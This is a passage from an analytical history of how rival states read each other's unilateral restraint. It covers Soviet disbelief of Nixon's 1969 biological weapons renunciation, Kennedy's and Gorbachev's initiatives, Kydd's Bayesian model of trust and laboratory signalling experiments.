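On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced lethal biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and he limited American research to defensive work such as immunisation. Soviet officials then had to judge this step, as Americans had judged the Soviet troop cut in 1956. Nixon's step went further than the troop cut because it gave up a whole class of weapons.

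The halt was genuine. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, reports that the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that American and foreign journalists watched the disposal. Alibek and Handelman (1999), in *Biohazard*, write that about 2,200 researchers and technicians lost their jobs. Most of the buildings at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the centre of the old programme, went to the National Cancer Institute, but a small army medical unit stayed to work on defences against germ attacks.

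Nixon gave up little that he valued, since his advisers had told him that biological warfare was impractical and he still had nuclear weapons. In *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology), Jonathan Tucker found it plausible that Nixon also wanted to persuade poorer countries that germ weapons were not worth having, although secret American trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. Anyone in Moscow who knew about those trials had a reason to doubt the official explanation, and perhaps to doubt that the program had stopped.

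In July 1969, four months before Nixon's announcement, Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons worldwide. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two superpowers dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site inspections. They signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. Nixon privately called the convention a "silly biological warfare thing" on the day he signed it, according to slides by the journalist David Hoffman, published by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2011).

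Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided to expand their own programme, which dated from 1928. Leitenberg places the Central Committee's approval at the end of 1971, months before the signing. The expanded programme used genetic engineering to make germs deadlier or more resistant to antibiotics. It eventually had 40 to 50 research and production sites, many of them run by Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian drug maker. Some of its factories were ready to start making thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of an order. The programme violated the convention from 1975.

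### What people in Moscow believed

Ken Alibek, who became second in command at Biopreparat and left for the United States in 1992, wrote, "We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement." But he was about 19 at the time and did not join the programme until the mid-1970s, so his "we" must rest on what older colleagues told him, or on what he and others believed later.

Other scientists have described how they came to believe that the Americans were still developing germ weapons. Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed former weapons scientists for their 2012 history and learned that all of them had been required to attend briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The officers told them that the American work was continuing and that the Soviet Union had to develop such weapons too. Some of the scientists thought this was a crude appeal to patriotism.

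Soviet officials also had one early chance to see Fort Detrick for themselves, when the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a group of four there in August 1972. The conversion to cancer research had hardly begun, so they saw the main building much as the army had left it. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. He may have been sincere, because a tour of an empty weapons laboratory cannot show where the work has gone, but a Soviet minister would probably have made a similar complaint whatever he thought.

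Zilinskas believes that the heads of the intelligence services must have known the renunciation was genuine, because they saw the raw reports. Alibek later came to a similar view about the most senior officials, reasoning that such capable spies would have found a programme if there had been one. Neither man had direct evidence of what these officials thought. Raw reports could show that the Americans had destroyed their stocks, but they could hardly prove that no secret laboratory had taken over the work, and some of them, as described below, said that one had.

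#### How far to trust the witnesses

The Soviet documents on the decision remain secret. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen scientists from the programme and dozens of other people, but could not determine why the Soviet Union had wanted the weapons. None of the scientists had a high enough clearance to know what the leaders had discussed, so their accounts are good evidence of what their superiors told them but much weaker evidence of why the leadership acted.

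The scientists also had a motive to remember being afraid. A scientist who spent years preparing plague for use in war can feel less guilty if he remembers believing that the Americans were doing the same. Those who admit that they found the briefings unconvincing are therefore more believable, because the admission reflects badly on them.

Another reason to check Alibek's account is his claim that the Soviet Union had adapted long-range missiles to carry germs by the 1970s. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviets ever had such a warhead. Alibek knew a great deal from working at the top of Biopreparat, but his position there doesn't make him reliable about what the army kept from its scientists or about events before he arrived.

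### Why a real halt was hard to see

Defensive and offensive preparations are generally hard to tell apart in a security dilemma, and especially so with biological weapons. Researchers testing whether a vaccine protects against inhaled anthrax have to grow anthrax, turn it into a mist and expose animals to it, just as someone developing an anthrax weapon does. The Soviet Union had long run its defensive and offensive work side by side, often in the same institutes, so its officials had good reason to wonder whether the same was true at Fort Detrick, where a defensive unit hired former weapons scientists and grew every year.

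The amount produced is a better clue to a programme's purpose than the kind of work. The US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that the size and scope of the Soviet programme went far beyond anything defence could justify. But an outsider can use this test only after finding the sites, and a small offensive programme might pass it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that American intelligence on Soviet germ weapons in the 1970s was meagre and often of doubtful value. Western governments got their first detailed account from the director of a Soviet laboratory, who defected to Britain in 1989.

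Both countries had signed the same treaty, and for years neither could reliably tell from the outside whether the other was complying. Soviet officials may have found American cheating easier to imagine because they were cheating themselves. Alibek recalls that he and his colleagues thought the army unit at Fort Detrick hid its real purpose just as Biopreparat did.

According to another theory, the American government laboratories had closed, but universities and private companies had taken over their projects. Zilinskas says Russian officials still believed this when he wrote. The theory was false but not absurd, because before 1969 the army had placed 288 contracts for its germ programme with 73 educational institutions and 440 with 181 companies. A Soviet analyst who knew this could not rule out that some of the work continued under another name.

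Soviet readers could also mistake an author's own views in an American publication for official policy. In 1970 a US Army journal published an article on "ethnic weapons", engineered germs that would harm only certain races. In the Soviet Union, an article like that in a military journal would almost always have meant that the authorities approved of the idea. A Soviet general could easily have concluded that the Americans were working on such weapons, although the article was only one doctor's speculation.

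### The double agent

American agencies gave the Soviets more reason to disbelieve Nixon's announcement. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American research on chemical and biological weapons. After the announcement, they had a double agent tell the Soviets that the United States was continuing a secret programme to make germ weapons. According to Leitenberg, the rest of the government did not know. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

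A few invented numbers show how much damage such a message could do. Take a Soviet analyst who starts out undecided, with a 50% chance that the halt is real. The agent reports a secret programme, and the analyst thinks such a report four times as likely if the programme exists as if it doesn't. Later the Americans destroy their stocks in front of reporters, which the analyst thinks twice as likely if the halt is real. By Bayes's rule, the odds that it is real become:

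1 × (1/4) × 2 = 1/2, or a probability of about 33%

The destruction of the stocks alone would have raised the analyst's estimate to 67%. With the agent's report, which the Americans themselves had supplied, the analyst ends up more doubtful than at the start, despite making no error of reasoning.

Whether the messages changed Soviet policy is unclear. They stopped only months before the Central Committee approved the expansion, so the timing is consistent with an effect. The 2012 history, quoted in the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), suggested that they might have led to the massive growth of the Soviet anthrax programme and called the operation "a horrendous mistake". Two years later Leitenberg concluded that the messages had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He had interviewed former officials and senior scientists, and the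 Central Committee papers he had seen never mention the deception.

These papers date from 1986 to 1992, however, so what they omit is weak evidence about a decision made some fifteen years earlier. The interviews are better evidence, but few of the people behind that decision were still alive to question. The two conclusions are also compatible, because false reports could have persuaded the Soviet military to make more anthrax even if its leaders would have broken the convention anyway.

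### Sincere disbelief or a useful excuse?

Two men did the most to bring about the expansion, and both stood to gain from an American threat. Yuri Ovchinnikov was a gifted biochemist who advised the Politburo, the country's small ruling group. He wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen decades behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed a crank theory of heredity. He supposedly said that if scientists offered the Party ten medicines "nobody would support us", but one weapon would win full support. Zilinskas is not sure he said this, but several of the scientists interviewed thought that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in germ weapons and saw them as a way to gain money and influence.

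General Yefim Smirnov ran the existing programme and had to defend it. By the late 1960s it was producing so little that the military command had considered closing it, and some officers saw no need for biological weapons when they had nuclear ones. Nixon's decision gave these officers a new argument, because the Americans had apparently reached the same conclusion. Smirnov could answer that the American halt was a fraud. Zilinskas thinks he probably did, with help from military intelligence, which often exaggerated American strength to win money for new weapons.

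A step towards restraint can therefore provoke opposition inside the rival government. The more it helps officials who want to cut their own programme, the more reason the programme's defenders have to discredit it. They may convince other officials of claims they do not believe themselves.

Disbelief in Nixon's renunciation may not have been decisive, because the Soviet programme could have made sense even to someone who trusted him. Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision, and only one, the scientists' claim that the Soviet Union had to respond to similar American work, depends on the belief that the Americans were cheating. The others include an existing programme to build on, a civilian industry that could hide it, the military's general desire for new technology and its plans for possible wars with the United States and China. The Soviet military also valued surprise. Someone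 who believed that the Americans had stopped could have wanted the weapons even more, because a country that had given them up might be less ready for an attack.

Some evidence points the other way. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, describes a secret Soviet decree of August 1967 that reviewed the American programme and called for matching preparations. Soviet leaders were therefore responding, at least partly, to a programme that existed at the time. If they thought it had continued after 1969, they could have sincerely kept responding to it. However, Garthoff could not obtain the decree and found only a reference to it in an index of closed files.

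The Soviet programme outlasted much of the hostility that might explain it. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that senior members of Mikhail Gorbachev's government knew the programme was being concealed and discussed the concealment while Gorbachev was trying to slow the nuclear arms race. Hoffman, in the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, called this an unexplained "black hole" in Gorbachev's record. Most likely, disbelief in the American renunciation helped win support for the programme and motivate the people in it, but the Soviet Union would probably have had a large programme anyway.

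### What the visitors saw in 1991

In December 1991, a few days before the Soviet Union dissolved, Alibek and other Soviet specialists finally visited the American sites they had asked to see. At the Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, he was alarmed to find buildings laid out like part of a Soviet weapons plant. Then he noticed that the doors were rusty, the paint was flaking and there were no animals. At the Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, he picked up a notebook from a dusty floor and saw that the entries dated from 1973. By the end of that visit, he was convinced that the Americans had stopped their biological weapons program.

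The military officers in the delegation were not convinced. One member dismissed the trip as "eyewash". At Pine Bluff, an officer made the bus stop so that he could climb a water tower he found suspicious. Someone that suspicious takes an empty building as proof that the Americans have hidden things well, much as Dulles could take a friendly Soviet act as a sign of weakness. In principle the officers had a point, because no number of visits to old sites could rule out a laboratory somewhere else.

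The scientists' findings did not reach the country's leaders intact either. Alibek says that his superior at Biopreparat, who wanted to keep the organisation going, helped to write a summary claiming that the visit had proved the existence of an American weapons programme. The summary went to the Kremlin with the delegation's report. Alibek had fallen out with this man and is the only source used here for the story, but it fits the way Smirnov had probably used the American threat twenty years earlier.

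A government can therefore end a weapons programme completely, to the detriment of its own scientists, without reassuring a rival that cannot see what has ended. The United States destroyed its stocks, the part of the programme that reporters could watch, but doubts about hidden laboratories remained. Only a different kind of costly signal or much wider access might have reduced them.

This case cannot show how often states disbelieve a rival's restraint. Germ weapons are unusually easy to hide, American agencies were sending false reports, and powerful people in Moscow wanted a programme for their own reasons. Any one of these might have sustained Soviet disbelief, and because all three were present, we cannot tell which mattered most.

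## Kennedy's and Gorbachev's restraint, and what made it believable

Nixon gave up germ weapons in one large step and afterwards had little evidence to show a suspicious rival except empty buildings. Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, had already proposed a more gradual approach in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He advised the United States to take many small steps of restraint in full view and to invite the Soviet Union to reciprocate.

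Osgood took his idea from the arms race. In October 1961 he told Tocsin, a Harvard disarmament group, that the great powers were geared to respond to each other, according to the student newspaper's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). He reasoned that if each side matched the other's new weapons, it might also match a withdrawal. He called this an arms race in reverse and named the method GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction.

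Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes Osgood's rules. A government announces each step in advance as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and asks for some kind of response. It then takes the step without waiting for a promise. It continues for a considerable time even if the rival does nothing, but takes bigger risks only after the rival has responded. The steps should come from several fields, including trade, science and law as well as arms, and the rival should not be able to predict the next one. Osgood also insisted that the government be sincere, because he thought both allies and enemies would soon see through a pretence. Announcing the steps also makes the two sides less likely to make the unshared mistakes that Acemoglu and Wolitzky warn about.

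In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), the nuclear policy specialist Matthew Bunn explains that each step in the plan had to be small and reversible enough to be safe, yet large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary that something had changed. The plan's weak point is that these requirements can conflict. A step that is safe for a sincere government is often safe for an insincere one too, so it may not convince the adversary.

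### The summer of 1963

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. Over the next four months the two governments made a series of friendly moves, and the table adds what was already happening before each of them:

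| Date | Step | What was already under way |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Kennedy halts American tests in the atmosphere | Neither superpower had tested there since 1962 |
| 15 June | Khrushchev announces an end to the production of strategic bombers | Missiles were taking over the bombers' role |
| 20 June | The two governments agree to set up a hotline | Moscow had accepted the idea in April |
| 25 July | Negotiators agree on a treaty that bans all nuclear tests except those underground | Khrushchev had agreed to the talks before Kennedy spoke |
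| 9 October | Kennedy approves wheat sales to the Soviet Union | The Soviet harvest had failed |

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence "the Kennedy experiment" and argued that it had worked. Khrushchev had answered American initiatives with Soviet ones, and the thaw slowed in the autumn, when Washington became reluctant to continue. In the passages that Clinton St. Quarterly quotes, Etzioni attributes this reluctance partly to West German objections, the coming election year, and officials' belief that hopes were too high. He adds that the Soviets had begun to make offers of their own, which Washington had to answer to avoid spoiling the mood.

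The right-hand column of the table suggests that a good deal would have happened without Kennedy's initiatives, although many people still credit them with the treaty and Waging Nonviolence (2013) calls it their result. Nobody can test this, because there is no version of 1963 without the speech to compare. Both governments had wanted some kind of test ban for years. According to a history from the Hoover Institution, both attached importance to a complete ban, and Western leaders had sometimes suggested a halt to atmospheric tests while negotiators worked out how to check for underground ones. The two sides never agreed on those checks. By early 1963 the Soviets were offering three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven, so the obvious solution was a treaty that didn't cover underground tests.

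The United States and Britain had proposed such a treaty in August 1962, but the Soviet Union turned it down, then accepted a very similar one eleven months later. Since the terms had barely changed, either the Soviets' interests or their opinion of the Americans must have changed. The New York Review of Books points to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and to Khrushchev's desperate wish to escape the cost of the arms race. The crisis took place in October 1962 and the cost was an old problem, so neither depended on Kennedy's speech.

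The speech may still have helped Khrushchev to present an agreement as honourable. Kennedy had acknowledged how much the Soviet Union suffered in the Second World War, and Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that it was the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. He had reason to flatter a man he was bargaining with, but he also let Soviet newspapers print the text, which he did not have to do. Most likely, the speech made the treaty quicker and easier to reach but was not why either side wanted it.

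Kennedy also may not have been following Osgood's plan. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew the book. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said decades later that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Kennedy could have read the book without discussing it with Bundy. But if Bundy was right about the planning, the steps that followed were improvised responses, not a test of Osgood's method. Bunn adds that Etzioni stopped counting too early, because similar steps continued under President Johnson. The two countries also cut their production of nuclear material for weapons, their defence budgets and their troops in Central Europe.

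None of the early steps required much sacrifice. Clinton St. Quarterly notes that neither side gave up anything that would limit its later choices, and that both went on to test hundreds of weapons underground.

### The Soviet moratorium, 1985–1987

In the summer of 1985, less than five months after taking office, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until 1 January, or longer if the United States joined. It followed Osgood's rules closely, since Gorbachev announced it in advance, asked for a response and began without waiting for one. He extended it three times and kept it up for almost nineteen months while the Americans went on testing.

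Reagan refused to join. NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet* (1985) reported his explanation that the United States was behind in perfecting advanced weapons and would accept a permanent ban only after catching up. In The Press' *Moscow calls again for test pause* (1985), the explanation was that the United States still had to carry out tests the Soviets had already done. If so, a halt would have locked in a Soviet lead. Soviet officials replied that they had broken off their programme before it was finished. Both claims depended on secret information, so the public in either country could not tell which was right.

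Instead of halting American tests, Reagan invited Soviet observers to watch one in Nevada, and Moscow did not accept. Each government had made a gesture that suited its own policy and turned down the other's. Sending observers would have implied that testing was normal and only needed better monitoring, just as an American halt would have implied that nobody needed to test.

American officials mostly described the moratorium as propaganda. It worked as propaganda, and Time's *Disarming Tiff* reported that Washington's "brisk refusal" had given the Soviets an unexpected advantage in public relations. A year later the US government's monitoring service, FBIS (1986), judged that Gorbachev's latest extension seemed designed mainly to appeal to Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. That may well have been correct, but a leader can want both good publicity and the halt itself,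 as with Churchill's naval holiday.

The officials did respond to better evidence. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan on 5 December 1985 that American inspectors would be welcome in the Soviet Union if the United States joined the halt. Time reported that the administration suddenly began listening, because the Soviets had refused for 25 years to let foreigners near their most sensitive military sites. In the summer of 1986 Gorbachev let scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American organisation, install seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

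The United States still refused, and in August 1986 Charles Redman, a State Department spokesman, said that a moratorium was "not in our security interests", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986). This objection had nothing to do with trust, since American officials wanted to keep testing the weapons that NATO relied on even if the Soviet Union honestly stopped. The refusal is poor evidence of reactive devaluation, because the same officials would probably have rejected a test ban proposed by an American senator.

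The word "propaganda" is better evidence of bias, at least by the end of the moratorium. An insincere government could easily stop testing for five months, especially if it had just finished a series. It would be less likely to stop for a year and a half while its rival kept testing, so each extension should have made officials a little less certain that the offer was a trick. Some of them did take Gorbachev seriously. When he proposed in January 1986 to abolish nuclear weapons, the administration argued for more than a month over whether this was more propaganda. The National Security Archive, which has published the records, finds that Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, thought Gorbachev meant it.

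The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. By itself the moratorium had produced no agreement and left no lasting limit on either side.

### The cuts of December 1988

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces of about five million by 500,000 within two years. Soviet forces in Europe would lose 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft. The army would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. It would also withdraw units equipped to force a way across rivers. He did not make any of these steps conditional on American cuts.

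The speech astonished many people outside the White House. The National Security Archive (2018) quotes Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who called it "the most astounding statement of surrender in the history of ideological struggle". Andrew Goodpaster, a retired general who had commanded NATO's forces and advised Eisenhower, thought it was the most significant step since NATO was founded.

American intelligence had not expected Gorbachev to announce such a cut. An estimate written two weeks before his speech predicted that the Soviets would prefer to bargain for cuts on both sides. It allowed for a small withdrawal, perhaps from Hungary, but warned that they might reorganise their units to fight better and present the change as a reduction. Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA analyst of the Soviet Union, was testifying to a Senate committee while Gorbachev spoke. He admitted that if his office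 had forecast a cut of 500,000 a week before, "we would have been told we were crazy". It had been hard to get a hearing even for a cut of 50,000 or 60,000.

Gorbachev's troop cut made such an impression because he was giving up the tanks and river-crossing units that a surprise invasion of West Germany would have needed. He could have ordered a new nuclear test within weeks, but rebuilding those forces would have taken years, and NATO would have seen it happening. Khrushchev announced a cut more than twice as large in 1956, but his army remained well placed to attack, and he had nuclear weapons to replace the men he discharged.

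The decision also caused Gorbachev trouble at home. The National Security Archive's documents show that he brought only a narrow circle of advisers into it and never gave the full Politburo the figures. Many officers had to retire early or move into temporary housing, and their resentment strengthened the opposition that attempted a coup in August 1991. Western governments could see some of this friction, which made a trick less likely, since a leader who only wanted applause could have won it at less political risk.

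#### Who was not persuaded

When Gorbachev met Reagan and President-elect George H. W. Bush in New York that day, both said very little about the speech. Reagan remarked that it all sounded good to him, and Bush said he would need a little time to review the issues. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later wrote that the speech had created a "heady atmosphere of optimism" with a largely rhetorical flourish. He opposed an early summit because he thought Gorbachev would use it to declare the Cold War over and weaken the West's resolve.

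In a new intelligence estimate, analysts openly disagreed. Some thought the Soviets mainly wanted a breathing space from the competition and might well return to their old behaviour once their economy improved. Others saw a lasting change in how Soviet leaders defined their interests. The National Security Archive concludes that the second group was right, and that the sceptics' influence delayed possible arms reductions by at least a year. Bush did not meet Gorbachev again until December 1989, and the treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons that Gorbachev had hoped to sign in 1988 was not signed until 1991.

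This verdict draws on Soviet documents that Scowcroft could not read. In December 1988 the cuts were still a promise, and the first Soviet tanks did not leave Hungary until April 1989. Gorbachev was sincere about the tanks, but it would have been wrong to infer that he was open about everything. He told the Politburo that if the government published its real military spending, which he put at more than twice the American level, its new foreign policy would "go to hell". The secret germ weapons programme was also still running.

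Some Western officials worried more that voters would believe in the cuts than that the cuts were false. On the day of the speech, the Italian defence minister, Valerio Zanone, complained to an American envoy that parliaments were becoming "infected with the sense of diminished threat", which made military budgets hard to defend. An official with that worry has a reason to play down a rival's restraint even if he thinks it is real.

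### How much trust a state needs

The subtitle of a 1960s journal article, *Unilateral Initiatives*, called the approach a strategy in search of a theory. Kydd (2000) supplied a theory in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* and applied it to the end of the Cold War. Its central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

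In this theory, trust is a probability: the chance *p* that the rival is security-seeking. Suppose a security-seeking state has to choose between holding back and arming. It expects a security-seeking rival to hold back and an expansionist one to arm. Let R be the value of mutual restraint, T the value of exploiting the other's restraint, P the value of both arming and S the value of being exploited. Holding back is then worth *p*R + (1 − *p*)S on average, and arming is worth *p*T + (1 − *p*)P. Holding back is at least as good when

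*p* ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

P − S is the damage from being unarmed when the rival arms, and R − T is the benefit of matching the rival's restraint instead of exploiting it. If R is 4, T is 3, P is 2 and S is 0, the threshold is 2/3. A state that thinks its rival is only slightly more likely than not to be peaceful will therefore still arm, even though it prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome.

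Take an American official whose trust in the Soviet leaders stands at 0.4. Gorbachev offers to stop nuclear tests. Suppose that 90% of security-seeking governments in his position would make that offer, and that 60% of expansionist ones would too, because it is popular and easy to reverse. By Bayes's rule, the official's trust should become:

*p* = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.72 = 0.5

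The offer has improved the official's opinion, but not enough to change the decision. Now suppose that he starts again from 0.4 and Gorbachev disbands tank divisions, which only 10% of expansionist governments would do:

*p* = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86

This is well above the threshold. A step can bring this official to the threshold only if it is at least three times as likely to come from a security-seeking state as from an expansionist one. How rarely expansionist states would take the step matters much more than how often security-seeking states would.

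The analysts who thought the Soviets wanted a breathing space were in effect disputing the 10%. An expansionist government running out of money might also disband divisions, and MacEachin had been predicting that Gorbachev would have to spend less on the military. If 40% of expansionist governments in that position would have made the cut, the official's trust rises only to 0.6, and he still should not hold back.

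Two officials can also disagree rationally if they start with different opinions. Someone whose trust was 0.1 before the speech should have moved to 0.5 on the same evidence that took the first official to 0.86. A second step that required an equal sacrifice and had a different cause would then have raised the sceptic's trust to 0.9. So it was reasonable for Scowcroft, who began with very little trust, to demand more substantial action. It was less reasonable to delay the arms talks in which Gorbachev could have taken that action.

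#### When trust is not the obstacle

In 1963 a state that stopped testing in the atmosphere had little to fear from a cheat, because it could detect the radioactive debris of a nuclear explosion from far away and soon resume its own tests. Being exploited was therefore hardly worse than if both had tested. If S in the formula is 1.8 instead of 0, the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.17, so Khrushchev could have joined the halt while believing that Kennedy was probably an enemy.

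In 1985 the difficulty was the value American officials placed on a mutual halt. If they put it at only 1, less than the 2 they would get if both countries kept testing, they would have refused even if they trusted Gorbachev completely, and a signal that required more sacrifice could not have changed that. This also explains why Kennedy's halt and Gorbachev's first one had such different results, though both required fairly little sacrifice. Only Kennedy's reached a government that already wanted a test ban.

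### How large the first step has to be

Osgood wanted the first steps to be safe, but Kydd points out that a concession must carry some risk, though not too much, to be persuasive, so a step can be too safe. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes Kydd's model, in which two states meet twice, first over a smaller issue and then over a larger one. If the first issue is trivial, an expansionist state will hold back to win trust that it can exploit later.

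The payoffs above can show where the lower and upper limits lie. Let the expansionist state have the same payoffs, except that it gets 4 from exploiting the other and 3 from mutual restraint. Suppose each state's trust in the other is 0.4 and, for now, that the two issues are equally important. Holding back on the first issue would lower a security-seeking state's average payoff by 0.8, from 2.4 to 1.6, and an expansionist state's by 1.6, from 2.8 to 1.2. Being trusted would raise either state's payoff in the second meeting by 0.8.

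For the expansionist state the bluff is worthwhile only if the first issue is less than half as important as the second, because then it costs less than 0.8. A security-seeking state can afford to hold back as long as the first issue is no more important than the second. Any first step between those limits separates the two kinds of state. The same calculation for lower levels of trust gives much narrower ranges:

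| Trust on both sides | Smallest step that an expansionist state would not fake | Largest step that a security-seeking state would risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% of the main issue | 100% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 11.8% |

Kydd concluded that peaceful states can always find a suitable step, however little they trust each other. The table supports this, but at a trust of 0.1 a government would have to choose a step of almost exactly the right size, and nobody can weigh tank divisions against a future treaty that precisely. Offensive realists, who think that states can rarely be sure of each other's intentions, call this a Goldilocks problem. In the laboratory, Yoder and Haynes found that players reassured each other less often than the theory predicts, which gives some support to the realists' pessimism.

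Reforms at home can sometimes signal restraint with less military risk. Between 1985 and 1987 Gorbachev released dissidents from internal exile, made it easier for Jews to emigrate and allowed more open discussion. An American president could not have exploited these changes as he could have exploited a thinner Soviet front line, so Gorbachev could make them even if he trusted Washington very little. Many people in the West took them as a sign that he also wanted different relations abroad. They were weaker evidence of this than a cut in tanks, since a government can be liberal at home and aggressive elsewhere, but they had already softened Western opinion before the cuts of 1988.

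### Readers who do not update

These calculations all assume that the official honestly estimates how likely an expansionist state would be to take the step. An official who puts every act down to trickery instead assumes that an expansionist Soviet Union would disband its tank divisions just as readily as a peaceful one, so both probabilities are 0.9 and his trust stays at 0.4 after the speech and after every later step. This is how the inherent bad faith model that Holsti found in Dulles works, and no signal can overcome it, however much the sender gives up.

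The intelligence estimate of November 1988 came close to this kind of reasoning, since it offered an explanation for a Soviet reduction before Gorbachev announced one. But its warning about disguised reorganisation could be tested by watching whether the divisions disappeared. MacEachin told the senators that the CIA had never really studied whether the Soviet political system might transform itself. If it had, he said, he could not have published the result, because people would have been "calling for my head". This problem was harder to correct, because an analyst could revise his view correctly and still have no effect on policy if his superiors would not publish it.

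One sign that a sceptic can be persuaded is that he names in advance the evidence that would change his mind. Matlock did so in some hostile talking points about the test moratorium (*Note From Jack Matlock of the National Security Council Staff*, 1986). He wrote that if the Soviet Union wanted peace it would stop waging war, meaning the war in Afghanistan. If it wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons it would start reducing them, and if it wanted to end testing it would help to improve verification. By December 1988 Soviet troops were leaving Afghanistan, a treaty with on-site inspections was eliminating a whole class of missiles, and scientists from each country had measured a nuclear test on the other's territory. Matlock was by then the American ambassador in Moscow. In his memoirs he titled the chapter on the Bush administration's slow response to Gorbachev "Washington Fumbles".

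## Laboratory games and surveys in the United States and China

In a laboratory, experimenters can repeat the same meeting thousands of times, and they know which players are peaceful because they decide which ones will be. Nobody can rerun December 1988 with a more trusting White House to see whether Scowcroft was too slow to believe Gorbachev.

### A game with known intentions

Yoder and Haynes used this advantage to test Kydd's theory of reassurance on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates at Purdue University. A computer paired the players at random and made each of them benign or hostile. They knew their own type, but knew only the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. Each pair met twice, and each time both players chose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The second meeting paid as follows:

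| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Benign player cooperates | $1.00 | $0 |
| Benign player defects | $0.67 | $0.33 |
| Hostile player cooperates | $0.67 | $0 |
| Hostile player defects | $1.00 | $0.33 |

The benign player stands for a security-seeking state and the hostile one for an expansionist state. A hostile player always earns more by defecting. A benign player earns more by cooperating if the partner is more likely than not to cooperate, so the threshold of trust in this game is one half.

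The first meeting used the same payoffs multiplied by a number from 0.2 to 2. A player who cooperated with a defector lost about seven cents at 0.2 and about 67 cents at 2. The players then learned what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a 50-cent bonus and stated how sure they were before meeting again.

The three levels of trust and six sizes of first step made 18 combinations, and Yoder and Haynes chose the values to favour cooperation. If people had behaved as the theory assumes, benign players would have cooperated at the first meeting in 17 of the combinations, and two benign players would have been certain to cooperate at the second in 14 of them.

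Real players did much worse. With all levels of trust combined, pairs of benign players both cooperated at the second meeting just over 40% of the time at best. With high initial trust, the best figure was 54%. With low trust, at least one of them defected in 60 to 80% of cases, even when the first step was medium-sized.

Rates of mutual cooperation make individual players look more suspicious than they were. If two people each cooperate 73% of the time and choose independently, both will cooperate only about 53% of the time. Two governments that are each fairly willing to hold back could therefore still fail to both do so about half the time.

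The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Half of all players were benign, assuming the three levels of trust were equally common. With the smallest first step, benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so such a move gave a partner little information. With the largest step, they made nearly 85%. But many benign players would not take so large a risk, so cooperation at the second meeting was most common after first steps of medium size.

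#### Why benign players held back

Some of them may simply have disliked risk. Cooperation at the second meeting paid a dollar or nothing, while defection paid 67 or 33 cents. If the partner was equally likely to cooperate or defect, both choices were worth 50 cents on average, and a cautious person would defect.

Caution does not fully explain why benign players defected, because they did so 43% of the time in conditions where it made sense to cooperate. When trust was high and the first step was 0.6 times the size of the second, players could expect 91 cents if they cooperated at the first meeting and 65 cents if they defected, given how other players actually behaved.

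These defectors were also worse at reading their partners. When they saw a partner cooperate, their trust rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for the players who had cooperated. They guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, while the cooperators did so 79% of the time. Playing more rounds did not change how people behaved. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait of some people, since many others in the same position took the risk.

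It is hard to say whether governments would do better. Yoder and Haynes accept that officials, who have more experience, might follow the theory more closely than students do. But the students knew the exact odds that a partner was benign and the exact value of every outcome, while an American official who receives a Chinese call for a halt knows neither.

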